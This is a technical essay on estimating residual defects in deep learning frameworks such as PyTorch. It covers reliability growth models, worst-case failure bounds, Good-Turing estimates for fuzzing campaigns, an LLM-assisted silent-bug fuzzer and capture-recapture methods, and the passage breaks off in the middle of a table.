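Adding up the risks of individual defects requires knowing how many there are, *N*. Since the early 1970s, engineers have tried to estimate this number from how quickly testers find bugs. If testers found 60 bugs last year and only 30 this year, the bugs seem to be running out. To quantify this trend, engineers use a reliability growth model, in which they fit a curve to the times of past discoveries and extend it to predict future ones.

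### Three growth models

One of the earliest models comes from Jelinski and Moranda (1972), in *Software reliability Research*. A program starts with *N* defects, each of which adds the same amount φ to the failure rate. Whenever the program fails, programmers fix the defect responsible at once and introduce no new one. Before the *i*-th failure, the rate is therefore

λᵢ = (*N* − *i* + 1) × φ

With 50 defects and a φ of 0.02 failures per day, the program fails about once a day at first, and about once every two days after 25 fixes. A plot of the failure rate against the number of fixes is a straight line that reaches zero at *N*. Littlewood and Sofer explain in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model* that extending this line is a poor way to find *N*, because the data all lie towards its left end and a small error in the slope causes a large error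 in the estimate of *N*.

Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, treat discoveries as random events whose rate declines over time. The expected number of defects found by time *t* is

*m*(*t*) = *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*))

where *a* is the total number of defects and *b* is the rate at which testers find each one. The curve rises steeply, then flattens towards *a*. The number remaining is *a* − *m*(*t*).

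Two counts are enough for a simple fit. Suppose testers have found 60 defects by month 12 and 90 by month 24, and let *x* = e^(−12*b*), the fraction of defects that survive a year of testing. Then

*a*(1 − *x*) = 60

*a*(1 − *x*²) = 90

Since 1 − *x*² = (1 − *x*)(1 + *x*), dividing the second equation by the first gives 1 + *x* = 1.5. So *x* = 0.5, *a* = 120, and 30 defects remain, but this result changes sharply with the second count.

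| Defects found by month 24 | Estimated total *a* | Estimated remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 | 10 |
| 90 | 120 | 30 |
| 100 | 180 | 80 |
| 110 | 360 | 250 |
| 120 | no finite answer | no finite answer |

Ten more discoveries in the second year nearly triple the estimated number of remaining defects, and 20 more multiply it by eight. Chance alone can produce part of this variation. If the model is right and testers should expect to find 30 defects in the second year, the standard deviation of the count is about 5.5. They could therefore find 20 or 40, and estimate that 10 or 80 remain, respectively.

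Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, use a curve that never levels off:

*m*(*t*) = α ln(1 + β*t*)

This curve also passes exactly through 60 at month 12 and 90 at month 24, with α about 62.3 and β about 0.135 per month. By month 120, the Goel-Okumoto curve predicts that testers will have found practically all of its 120 defects, while the logarithmic curve predicts that they will have found 177. Both curves fit the two counts exactly, so the counts can't be used to choose between them. The logarithmic curve also rises without limit, so it can't be used to calculate how many defects remain.

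### How accurate have the predictions been?

Few, if any, published studies fit bug discovery curves to deep learning frameworks, so the evidence comes from other software. *Software Reliability Growth Models* (Wood, 1996) gives some of the most detailed results. Wood tried nine models on four software releases at Tandem Computers, whose customers needed their machines to run without interruption, and got the best results from the Goel-Okumoto model.

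| Tandem release | Predicted residual defects | Defects found in first year of use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 34 |
| 2 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 23 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 |

Three of these predictions are very close. Release 2 went to very few customers, who had little opportunity to find its defects, so Wood combined it with release 3, which was very similar and whose testing overlapped. The combined prediction was 33 defects, and 28 were found. This correction was sensible, but it shows that the last column counts only the defects somebody discovered. A prediction can match that count perfectly while many other defects remain in the code.

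Wood acknowledges that these figures required adjustments and that no single method worked for every release. At the end of testing on release 1, eight models predicted totals between 102 and 462 defects from the same data. The ninth, the logarithmic model, gave 160 with an artificial cut-off. Testers and customers eventually found 134. The Goel-Okumoto model had predicted 133, but nobody could have known in advance that it would be the right choice. The width of the 90% confidence interval was often more than twice the predicted number of remaining defects.

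Littlewood and Sofer had worse results with the Jelinski-Moranda model on failure data that Musa had collected. For one system, from the 25th failure onwards, the model repeatedly estimated that no defects remained, and each time the program failed again. For another system, the estimated total number of defects was infinite throughout the first 150 failures. On almost every data set, the model overestimated the program's reliability.

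A likely reason is the assumption that all defects contribute equally. *Software reliability*, which describes an experiment with repeated runs on independently generated inputs, reports that the failure rates of individual defects varied widely, and concludes that this invalidates many popular models. Suppose a program has ten defects that each cause a failure every ten days and 1,000 that each cause one every 10,000 days. It fails 1.1 times a day at first. After about a month, testers have found all ten frequent defects and perhaps three of the rare ones, and the rate is down to 0.1 a day. If the failure rate is plotted against the number of defects found, a straight line through those two points reaches zero at about 14 defects, which suggests that only one remains when there are actually 997.

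The largest body of evidence on open-source software concerns how well growth models fit recorded defect counts, not how well they predict future ones. Mičko, Chren and Rossi (2022), in *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software*, applied nine models to 88 GitHub projects with 383,788 recorded defects. The average R², the share of the variation in the counts that a curve accounts for, ranged from 0.90 for the worst model to 0.98 for the best. They conclude that growth models suit open-source software well.

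Models fitted to cumulative counts easily reach a high R² because the counts can only rise. A straight line through the first 24 months of the Goel-Okumoto curve above has an R² of about 0.97, yet it implies that testers will keep finding defects at the same rate forever. Mičko and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Rahmani and colleagues in which the best-fitting model made the worst predictions.

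### Do frameworks meet the assumptions?

The Jelinski-Moranda and Goel-Okumoto models apply to a program whose code changes only when someone fixes a defect. If one large block of code is added during testing, Wood fits separate curves to the data from before and after the addition, then adjusts the discovery times to what they would have been if the new code had been present from the start. But each PyTorch release includes thousands of commits, so there is no single date at which to split the data.

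Continuous change can also make the curve uninformative. If developers add five defects a month and users find five a month, the discovery curve is a straight line and the number of defects in the code stays constant. That number is 100 if each defect has a 5% chance of discovery per month and 500 if the chance is 1%, but the curve is the same in both cases.

Another difficulty is that the models work best when *t* measures the amount of testing, but bug trackers record dates. Wood compared the two measures for release 4, in which testers and customers eventually found 51 defects.

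| Week of testing | Total predicted from test hours | Total predicted from calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 48 | 457 |
| 16 | 48 | 178 |
| 17 | 50 | 125 |
| 18 | 51 | 101 |
| 19 | 52 | 85 |

Before week 15, the calendar-time fit produced no estimate. Nobody can add up the hours people spend running PyTorch, so a curve drawn from its issue tracker has to use calendar time. A month with few bug reports may then mean that the code is improving, or that many users are on holiday.

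Bug reports are also an unreliable substitute for failures. *On Reporting Performance and Accuracy Bugs for Deep Learning Frameworks* (Long, 2022) retrieved 22,522 reports on ten frameworks from 2014 to 2019, including 9,471 on TensorFlow and 3,217 on PyTorch. It then examined 664 reports about speed, memory, hanging or accuracy more closely. Depending on the framework, between 69% and 100% of the closed reports in this group were unrelated to an actual bug or remained unclassified.

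Noisy bug reports can still produce a usable fit. At Tandem, 30–40% of problem reports were duplicates or not defects, but Wood could use raw reports in place of confirmed defects because that proportion stayed fairly steady. There is less reason to expect a steady proportion in a public tracker, because its users change and so do the habits of the people who sort the reports. Chen and colleagues had to go through more than three years of PyTorch's bug-fixing pull requests (proposed code changes) to collect 250 bugs, but only about 14 months of TensorFlow's. Differences in how the two projects label and merge fixes could explain this gap as easily as differences in quality.

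Fixes are imperfect too. Wood notes that repairs introduce new defects, and that testers usually check repaired code less thoroughly than the original. Some bugs are never fixed. In Long's sample, around half of the reports that revealed a bug did not lead directly to a patch. One possible outcome was a workaround that left the framework's code unchanged, in which case the bug is still in the code after being counted on the discovery curve.

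A discovery curve may flatten only because the current testing methods have found nearly everything they can find, and new methods can make it rise again. Li and colleagues' testing tool, for instance, raised the count for torch.compile even though the compiler had not become worse. AI systems that write tests or inspect code could have the same effect on a larger scale. In the example with 90 defects found and an estimated 30 left, a new tool that found 40 more would show that the estimate was too low.

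### A bound that does not extend the curve

In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield ask how much harm a still-undetected defect can do, rather than extrapolating. A defect that often causes failures has probably been found already, and one that very rarely causes them matters little, so the worst defect is one that causes failures at a rate in between.

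Let a defect cause a failure with probability λ per job, and assume that developers detect and fix it the first time it does so. The probability that it survives *T* jobs is (1 − λ)^*T*, or about e^(−λ*T*). Its expected contribution to the failure probability of the next job is therefore

λ × e^(−λ*T*)

To find the largest possible value, set the derivative with respect to λ to zero:

e^(−λ*T*) × (1 − λ*T*) = 0

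This gives λ = 1/*T*, so the maximum contribution is 1/(e*T*). The table shows the contributions of three defects after 100,000 jobs.

| Failure probability per job (λ) | Probability of surviving 100,000 jobs | Expected contribution to next job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.000000005 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.37 | 0.0000037 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.90 | 0.0000009 |

For *N* defects the contributions add up to at most

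P(failure in next job) ≤ *N*/(e*T*)

With 50 defects and 100,000 jobs, the bound is about 0.00018, or one job in 5,400. It limits an expected value, so it has no confidence level. It is about six times the 3/*n* bound that 100,000 jobs without a failure would give, but it still holds if there are failures, as long as developers fix the defects that caused them.

Calculating the bound still requires a value for *N* at the start of the period, and the bound is proportional to *N*, so any error in *N* changes it by the same factor. Bishop and Bloomfield leave *N* to be estimated by other methods, such as from the size of the code. Growth-curve estimates of 30, 80 and 250 remaining defects would give bounds of about 0.00011, 0.00029 and 0.00092. This eightfold range is uncomfortably wide, but an engineer can allow for it by using the highest estimate.

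Field data support the bound reasonably well. Bishop and Bloomfield tested it on experimental programs with 31 known defects, on two of Musa's data sets and on a telephone switch. For the field systems, they assumed the true number of defects was about 1.5 times the known number. Over the long term, the time between failures mostly stayed above the predicted minimum, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. It sometimes fell below the minimum, probably because usage had changed. One bad point in the experiment came from a faulty repair. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derive a less pessimistic bound for defects whose failure rates follow a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

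Bishop and Bloomfield argue that defects introduced by repairs or upgrades make little difference in the long run, because the same reasoning applies to them from the day they enter the code. But a framework may be upgraded too often to reach the long run. Ten defects that entered 1,000 jobs ago have a bound of 10/(e × 1,000), or about 0.0037, which is 20 times the bound for the 50 old defects.

A change of operational profile causes a similar problem. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) calculates the effect for a small program with two branches of equal length. If tests take one branch 99% of the time and real use divides evenly between the two, the bound rises about 17-fold. A carmaker has this problem if its compiler settings are rare among PyTorch's other users.

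### What silence does to both methods

Silent defects barely affect a discovery curve. If the first example had 1,000 silent defects in addition to its 120, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per month of being reported, they would add only two or three reports in two years. The Goel-Okumoto fit would then give a total of about 125 and a remainder of about 32, but the true remainder would be about 1,028. More data of the same kind would not help much, since the fitted curve describes the defects that people notice.

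In the Bishop-Bloomfield bound, silence breaks the assumption that developers fix a defect at its first failure. If people notice each corruption with probability *q*, a defect that corrupts a model with probability λ per job survives *T* jobs with probability of about e^(−*q*λ*T*). Its expected contribution is then λ × e^(−*q*λ*T*), which is largest at λ = 1/(*qT*). The bound becomes

P(corrupted model in next job) ≤ *N*/(e*qT*)

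Bishop and Bloomfield give a related bound, *Nd*/(e*T*), for systems in which a defect must cause *d* failures before anyone corrects it. If each failure is noticed with probability *q*, a defect causes 1/*q* failures on average before anyone notices it, and substituting *d* = 1/*q* into their bound gives the same result.

For 50 defects, 100,000 jobs and a *q* of 0.001, the bound rises from 0.00018 to 0.18, which is useless for a safety argument. Reducing it to 0.001 would take about 18 million jobs under a stable profile. The worst case behind the 0.18 bound is extreme, with 50 undiscovered defects that each corrupt one model in 100. Many engineers would reply that somebody would surely have noticed, which is a claim that *q* is higher than 0.001.

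Using an average *q* can also make the bound far too low. Suppose 40 of the 50 defects always come to light when they corrupt a model, and the other ten do so only once in 10,000 times. The average *q* is 0.8, which gives a bound of 0.00023. The separate bounds for each defect add up to 0.37, nearly all of it from the ten that rarely come to light.

### What growth models are good for

In fairness, most growth models were never meant to certify the absence of rare, silent errors. *Using Software Reliability Models to Predict Field Failure Rates* (1988), which concerns AT&T's telephone switches, lists two practical uses for them, judging whether software is ready to deploy and planning the resources to deal with customers' problems afterwards. *Experiences with Software Reliability Measurement* (1989) adds controlling changes to systems in the field and evaluating software engineering methods.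 Wood wanted a model whose weekly predictions varied by no more than about 10% and came reasonably close to what customers later reported. A prediction of 33 defects when customers find 28 is accurate enough for a manager deciding how many support engineers to hire.

The models are also useful for comparing versions under steady testing. A framework's developers could run the same kind of generated tests on each version, with the same oracle and number of machine hours. If one version gives four wrong results per 1,000 hours and the next gives 12, they have a good reason to delay its release, whatever the value of *N*. If testers are still finding wrong-output defects at an undiminished rate, a safety argument's claim that few remain is hard to defend. A falling rate supports that claim only weakly.

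A fuzzing campaign against one frozen version comes closest to the conditions these models need, because the code stays the same and the fuzzer can log every test.

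## What does a fuzzing campaign that finds nothing new prove?

Suppose a fuzzer has run for a week on one frozen version of a compiler and has stopped finding defects. Hamlet and Taylor argued that such a campaign cannot give any confidence that the compiler is free of defects, even if it runs for a year. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) addresses the more modest question of how likely the next test is to reveal something new, a problem ecologists have worked on for decades.

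### Testing as a survey of species

Böhme treats a fuzzing campaign like an ecologist's survey of how many insect species live in a rainforest. The ecologist catches a large sample and sorts it by species. A few species turn up constantly, many turn up once or twice, and others don't turn up at all. In fuzzing, each test input is a captured insect, and its species is whatever the test showed, such as the path it took through the code or the defect it triggered. Böhme hypothesizes that the rare species in the sample carry the information about the missing ones. If the last catch still contains many insects of species not caught before, the survey is far from complete.

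The estimate that Böhme uses comes from wartime codebreaking. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while working on the German navy's Enigma machine. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that a test shows species *i*. Assume that each test shows exactly one species, and that all tests are independent draws from the same generator. Species *i* is still unseen after *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*, so the expected probability that the next test shows a new species is

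*U*(*n*) = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*

Nobody knows the *p*ᵢ, but anyone can count the singletons, the species that appeared exactly once. Any of the *n* tests could have been the one that showed species *i*, so it is a singleton with probability *np*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n*−1). Adding this up over all species and dividing by *n* gives

expected singletons / *n* = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n*−1)

The right-hand side is *U*(*n* − 1), the chance of something new one test earlier, which for large *n* is practically the same as *U*(*n*). The Good-Turing estimate is therefore

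*U* ≈ singletons / tests

Suppose a fuzzer generates 20 small networks and records which sequence of optimisations the compiler applies to each. Nine networks get sequence A, six get B, three get C, one gets D and one gets E. Two sequences appeared only once, so the chance that the next network gets a new sequence is about 2/20, or 0.1. This could mean one missing sequence with a probability of 0.1 or a hundred with a probability of 0.001 each. Estimating the number of missing sequences takes a different calculation, which uses overlaps between samples.

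Real tests run thousands of lines of code, so each one shows many species. Dividing the number of singletons by the number of tests therefore estimates the expected number of new code elements in the next test, which can be greater than 1. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth test enters a long, unvisited part of a program. The number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021, which would put the probability of finding something new at 10.21. They propose counting the tests that contain at least one singleton instead. The example has three such tests, which gives a sensible estimate of 0.03.

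This works well in practice. In one 24-hour run on FreeType, a library that draws fonts, the 425 singletons came from only 59 tests. When the fuzzer ran as many tests again, 58 of them reached new code. The estimate is less reliable when the counts are small. After six hours on libpng, an image library, nine tests contained a singleton, but only one test in the next batch reached new code.

### What the estimate bounds

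The number is the probability that the next input from the same generator will reveal new behaviour that the same oracle can recognise. Böhme limits the guarantee to "detectable" vulnerabilities. The number measures the chance of finding a defect, not the chance that one exists. A compiler could be certain to contain a defect even if the next random test has a one in 100 million chance of hitting it.

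When the species are pieces of code, the estimate is also a very loose bound on defects, because most newly reached code is not faulty. Lee and Böhme ran a fuzzer on four programs with bugs it could find within a day. On average, the Good-Turing estimate overstated the chance of hitting a new bug by a factor of about 125 to 3,600, depending on the program. Lee and Böhme's own estimate overstated it by a factor of about 40 to 350.

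If the campaign has found no defects, the 3/*n* formula for a clean record is simpler than Good-Turing and usually tighter. After a million independent tests without a wrong result, the chance of one in the next test is at most 0.000003 at 95% confidence. If the same tests left 425 singletons in the code coverage, Good-Turing would give 0.000425, with no confidence level. If they left no singletons, it would give zero, which is not credible, so Lee and Böhme replace a count of zero with one.

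Good-Turing is more useful when the campaign has found some defects. Suppose a million tests hit 12 different defects, three of them only once, and no test hit more than one. The chance that the next test hits a thirteenth defect is about three in a million. The clean-record formula doesn't apply to this campaign because some tests failed.

### Fuzzers that adapt

The derivation assumes that each *p*ᵢ stays fixed, but many modern fuzzers violate this assumption by design. A greybox fuzzer monitors which code each input reaches, keeps any input that reaches new code as a seed, and alters the seeds to make later inputs. This makes it much better at finding defects, but it also means that the probability of discovering a particular defect rises as the campaign goes on. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call the result adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*.

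Suppose a defect occurs only when a compiler fuses two rare operations and then receives an empty tensor. Starting from scratch, a fuzzer might produce this combination once in 100 million tests. Once it has kept a seed with the two fused operations, the rate might rise to once in 10,000. The million tests it ran before finding the seed provide almost no information about its present chances, but the Good-Turing estimate averages over them and is therefore too low.

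Böhme and colleagues proposed two kinds of correction. Both use the fact that the distribution of tests changes only when the fuzzer adds a seed. The Reset estimator counts singletons only in the tests since a recent addition. The Mean Local estimator keeps a separate record for each seed, makes a Good-Turing estimate from each record, and averages them:

*U* ≈ Σ *w*ₜ × (singletons from seed *t* / tests from seed *t*)

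where *w*ₜ is the probability that the fuzzer picks seed *t* next. A seed without singletons gets 1/(tests + 2), and a seed that the fuzzer has not yet used gets 1. Suppose the fuzzer picks one seed half the time, and 10,000 tests from it have left five singletons. It picks another 40% of the time, and 998 tests from that one have left none. The last seed is new, and its probability is 10%. The estimate is

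0.5 × 0.0005 + 0.4 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

and nearly all of it comes from the seed about which nothing is known.

When Lee and Böhme tested both corrections on eight programs, Reset's estimate was at least 100 times too low on every program and about 2,600 times too low on average. Mean Local's was about 70 times too high on average, partly because of unused seeds, and their own refinement reduced this to about 33 times. In a safety argument, Reset's error is dangerous because it makes the software look safer than it is, while Mean Local's is a nuisance.

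It is probably better to look for defects with an adaptive fuzzer and then measure what is left with a fixed generator. Lee and Böhme did their non-adaptive experiments with an ordinary greybox fuzzer whose feedback they had switched off. The alternative is to run the adaptive fuzzer for longer. In a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing on six programs, Böhme found that the bias of his estimates shrank as campaigns grew longer. One proposed rule is to continue until the number of code elements seen exactly twice equals the number seen exactly once. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) presents only the plan for an experiment to test this rule.

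### Checking the estimators against a known answer

Lee and Böhme judged each estimate by continuing the same campaign, which shows what the fuzzer finds next but not everything it could eventually find. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, designed a stricter test for estimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach. They plan to generate random grammars and turn each into a parser, a program that reads text in that grammar. Because they build the parsers themselves, they know which code is reachable, and they add some unreachable code so that an estimator that always returns 100% will be wrong.

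The design calls for 100 parsers averaging 100,000 lines each. An adaptive fuzzer will run on each parser 100 times, for at least 24 hours each time, which adds up to at least 27 years of machine time. For each of 12 estimators, the team will check whether the true value consistently lies inside the 90% confidence interval. They will also fuzz 32 real programs, for which nobody knows the true value. The estimators work on tests grouped into time blocks of arbitrary length, so an estimator is faulty if its estimates from 15-minute and 60-minute blocks don't roughly agree.

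The paper is a registered report, which sets out the design before the experiment is done, so it has no results. Largely the same team has since published a smaller study of seven programs, *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026). It describes existing estimators as sometimes inaccurate and unstable, and often too high. The team fitted six probability distributions to the discoveries instead, but the best-fitting one gave estimates no more accurate than the existing ones, much as growth models with a high R² can predict badly. The team's plan for the adaptive-bias experiment, however, cites earlier evaluations in which the estimates were systematically too low, so even the direction of the error is unsettled.

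These results don't count directly against Good-Turing, which estimates something easier, the chance that the next test finds something new. A thousand branches that each appear once in a billion tests add a lot to the total amount of reachable code, but only one in a million to that chance. Still, the good results for Good-Turing come from programs such as font, image and database libraries. A compiler that rewrites numerical code could behave differently.

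### What the oracle cannot see

These calculations assume that the fuzzer recognises a defect when it triggers one. To detect silent defects in deep learning libraries, fuzzers have mostly relied on differential testing between a CPU and a GPU. In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) divide silent bugs into nine types and conclude that only one, wrong gradients, has a fully general oracle. By their count, three earlier fuzzers together covered three of the nine.

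Their own tool, TransFuzz, gets its oracles from old bug reports. It rests on the idea that functions with similar purposes tend to have similar bugs, and it uses language models at every stage:

- A model reads a past PyTorch issue together with its fix. It extracts the faulty function, the conditions that triggered the bug, and a check that would have revealed it. The team used 7,466 issues.
- Another model writes a short description of what each PyTorch function does. TransFuzz converts the descriptions into vectors and ranks the 1,000 functions most similar to the faulty one.
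- TransFuzz takes ten of these functions at a time. For each, a model adapts the triggering conditions and the check, and writes a complete test program. If a function turns out to be faulty, TransFuzz adds the ten functions most similar to it. It stops when a round finds no new bug.
- When a check fires, a model decides whether the bug is real, using a log of the program's variables as it ran.

The last stage is necessary because a check that is right for one function can be invalid for another. In one old bug, compiled multiplication gave different results for *a* × *b* and *b* × *a*. TransFuzz applied the same check to a function that calculates remainders, where the order should matter, since 7 divided by 3 leaves 1 and 3 divided by 7 leaves 3. To remove such cases, the model compares the symptoms with those of the original bug and assesses whether the check would also flag a correct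 function. It then checks whether the developers' reason for calling the original behaviour a bug still applies, and generates an argument for the opposite conclusion before giving a verdict.

On PyTorch 2.6 and 2.7, TransFuzz generated 35,909 test programs and found 31 silent bugs and 25 crashes, for $89 in model fees. With patterns from PyTorch it also found 23 crashes in TensorFlow and MindSpore, Huawei's framework. Zhang and colleagues did not look for silent bugs there, because they thought the checks would not carry over reliably between frameworks. The silent bugs in PyTorch were distributed as follows:

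| Type of silent bug | General oracle? | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Function does not work as expected | No | 14 |
| Wrong displayed message | No | 7 |
| Wrong output | No | 4 |
| Wrong gradient | Yes | 1 |
| CPU and GPU differ | Partial | 1 |
| Compiled and uncompiled code differ | Partial | 1 |
| TorchScript and uncompiled code differ | Partial | 1 |
| Wrong save or reload | No | 1 |
| Unexpectedly slow | No | 1 |

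"Partial" means that a comparison can catch differing numbers but not other kinds of misbehaviour.

Anyone using the total of 31 in a safety argument should first discount it somewhat, because a wrong message or a slow function does not corrupt a model. Two of the four wrong outputs came from functions that only report whether a feature is available. Five of the seven message bugs are in a single report to PyTorch, so they may well have a common cause. The remaining bugs include some serious ones, such as a wrong gradient for hardswish (a function used between a network's layers) and a wrong result from a basic addition function.

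The age and visibility of the bugs matter more than their number. Of the 31, 23 (74%) had been in PyTorch for more than three years, and 30 (almost 97%) could not be detected by comparing a CPU with a GPU. A fuzzer that relied on this comparison could have run until it found nothing new, and its developers could have correctly calculated a tiny probability of finding anything in the next test, while those 30 bugs remained in the code. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with five other fuzzers on PyTorch 2.6, making sure as far as they could that the tools tested the functions in which TransFuzz had found bugs. Three found one silent bug each, a difference between CPU and GPU, and the other two found none.

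TransFuzz is also likely to miss new kinds of defect, because it looks for variations on bugs that have already been reported. Only one of the bugs it listed was a difference between compiled and uncompiled code, whereas the tool that Li and colleagues built specifically for torch.compile found 23 wrong-output bugs there. In a trial on cases with known answers, TransFuzz's final stage discarded about 10% of the real bugs. In the main campaign, 28.58% of its alarms were false. One false alarm concerned gradients that differed between compiled and uncompiled code. PyTorch's developers first marked it as high priority and took several rounds of discussion to decide that it was acceptable rounding, so no automatic oracle can be expected to get every such case right.

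A TransFuzz run that stops finding bugs also proves little, because the tool ends its search for variations on a bug after one round without a discovery, and a round may be only ten tests. Even if those tests were independent, ten tests without a failure would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability of up to 26%.

### From generated tests to real jobs

If a fixed generator produces a million random networks and the oracle detects no wrong results, the 3/*n* bound of 0.000003 applies to networks from that generator. But a carmaker needs a claim about its own jobs, and most fuzzers are designed to produce unusual inputs rather than typical ones.

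The defect in the earlier example corrupts every network compiled to process one image at a time in 16-bit arithmetic. Half of the carmaker's jobs use these settings. If only one in a million generated networks uses them, the whole campaign has a 0.37 probability of missing the defect.

The gap can be written as a ratio. Let *G*(*x*) be the probability that the generator produces job *x*, *P*(*x*) the probability of the same job in the operational profile, and *k* the largest value of *P*(*x*)/*G*(*x*) for any job. Then no job is more than *k* times as likely in real use as in the campaign, and so

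probability of corruption in a real job ≤ *k* × probability of corruption in a generated job

In the example, *k* is at least 500,000. The oracle needs a similar allowance. If it recognises a share *s* of the corruptions that occur in the campaign, then *n* independent tests without an alarm give

P(corrupted model) ≤ 3*k*/(*sn*) at 95% confidence

For a million tests, the bound depends heavily on the two new terms.

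| Largest ratio *k* | Share recognised *s* | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.000003 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.00006 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.1 |

The value of 0.03 is roughly the share of TransFuzz's silent bugs that a CPU-GPU comparison could detect. It is not a fair estimate of *s*, because TransFuzz was designed to find bugs that such comparisons miss, and many of the bugs it found corrupt nothing. Planted faults would give better evidence of *s*. An oracle that cannot detect a class of defects gives no bound for that class, whatever its average detection rate.

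For compilation, the tester can at least partly control *k*. A carmaker can build a generator around its own network, number formats and hardware, and vary the layer sizes, weights and images within the range it expects to use. Training is much harder to cover. The defect in the ByteDance run appeared after 3,081 steps on a thousand GPUs, and no fuzzer trains a network at that scale. The generator's probability of producing such a job is zero, so *k* is infinite and the campaign supports no claim about it.

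Where a realistic generator is possible, using one lowers the bound far more than running a large number of random tests. With an oracle that recognises half of all corruptions, 30,000 clean tests drawn from the carmaker's own profile give a bound of 0.0002. A million clean random tests with a *k* of 1,000 give a bound 30 times as high.

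## What does the overlap between fuzzers say about the bugs none has found?

Testers can estimate how many bugs remain, which the Good-Turing estimate does not show, by running two fuzzers on the same version of a tool and counting the bugs that both find. If the two lists are nearly the same, there are probably few other bugs that such fuzzers could find, but if the lists barely overlap, there are probably many. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, put them back, and see what share of the next catch has marks.

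### Estimating a total from overlaps

Suppose fuzzer A finds *n*₁ bugs, fuzzer B finds *n*₂, and *m* bugs are on both lists. B has then found a share *m*/*n*₁ of A's bugs. If A's bugs are no easier for B than any others, B has found about the same share of all *N* bugs in the tool. So *n*₂/*N* = *m*/*n*₁, and

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If fuzzer A finds 30 bugs, fuzzer B finds 20 and they share 12, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. Together the fuzzers have found 38 different bugs, which leaves an estimated 12 that neither has found. The estimate is unstable when the overlap is small. If the fuzzers shared two bugs, the estimated total would be 300. With one shared bug it would be 600, and with none there would be no finite estimate.

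The same reasoning works for *k* fuzzers. If they search independently and each is equally likely to find any of the bugs, the probability that all of them miss a bug is the product of their separate probabilities of missing it. If they have found *D* different bugs in total, then

1 − *D*/*N* = (1 − *n*₁/*N*) × (1 − *n*₂/*N*) × … × (1 − *n*ₖ/*N*)

and one can find *N* by trial and error. For two fuzzers, this gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate again.

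Real bugs are not equally easy to find. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao allows for this by giving a lower bound instead of an estimate. Let *f*₁ be the number of bugs that exactly one fuzzer found and *f*₂ the number that exactly two found. Then

bugs that no fuzzer found ≥ ((*k* − 1)/*k*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

If every fuzzer has the same probability *p* of finding a bug, the probabilities that none, one or two of them find it are

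(1 − *p*)^*k*

*kp*(1 − *p*)^(*k*−1)

½*k*(*k* − 1)*p*²(1 − *p*)^(*k*−2)

Multiplying the first expression by the third gives (*k* − 1)/(2*k*) times the square of the second, so the formula is exact for the expected counts when all bugs have the same *p*. When *p* varies between bugs, the formula gives a lower bound on the expected number of missed bugs. Suppose five fuzzers find 20 bugs, with ten found by one fuzzer, five by two and five by three or more. The bound is 0.8 × 100/10 = 8 missed bugs, so the total is at least 28, subject to random variation.

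### When fuzzers are too alike or too different

The estimates are too high or too low depending on how the fuzzers differ. For example, suppose a compiler has 100 bugs and two fuzzers each find 22 of them.

In one case, 20 of the bugs are easy and 80 are hard. Each fuzzer finds an easy bug with probability 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.05. In the other case, half of the bugs are in code for mathematical operations and half are in code that manages memory. One fuzzer finds 40% of the first half and 4% of the second, and the other does the reverse.

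| | Expected bugs on both lists | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fuzzers | 4.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Same easy bugs | 16.4 | 30 | 100 |
| Separate areas | 1.6 | 303 | 100 |

When both fuzzers favour the easy bugs, 72 bugs remain after they have found 28 different ones, but the estimated total of 30 implies that only 2 remain.

Chao's formula gives the same two totals here, 30 and 303. The 30 is a valid lower bound but not much use, and the 303 is not a lower bound because the formula assumes that for any given bug, every fuzzer has the same chance of finding it. If no fuzzer can find a certain kind of bug, the counts would be the same whether a compiler contained ten or 10,000 of them.

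### A test on torch.compile

In April 2026, Li and colleagues published a study of torch.compile that provides a known number of bugs for checking the estimators. They started with 2,542 closed issues from two years of PyTorch's tracker. They discarded 581 feature requests and general questions, 379 issues that did not concern a compiler bug, and 1,329 about crashes and other problems that were not wrong outputs. Of the remaining 253, they dropped 93 that developers had not confirmed, 34 duplicates and ten without a clear cause. That left 116 confirmed correctness bugs, in which the compiled model silently gives a wrong output. In a separate count of a year's high-priority PyTorch issues, such bugs made up 19.2%, just behind torch.compile crashes at 19.57%.

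The team built a benchmark from the 77 bugs it could reproduce on a public release with an ordinary CPU or GPU and match to a developer's patch. It then ran five testing tools on PyTorch 2.0 to 2.7. A tool got credit for a bug if one of its tests gave a wrong result before the patch and a correct one after.

| Tool | How it produces tests | Bugs found |
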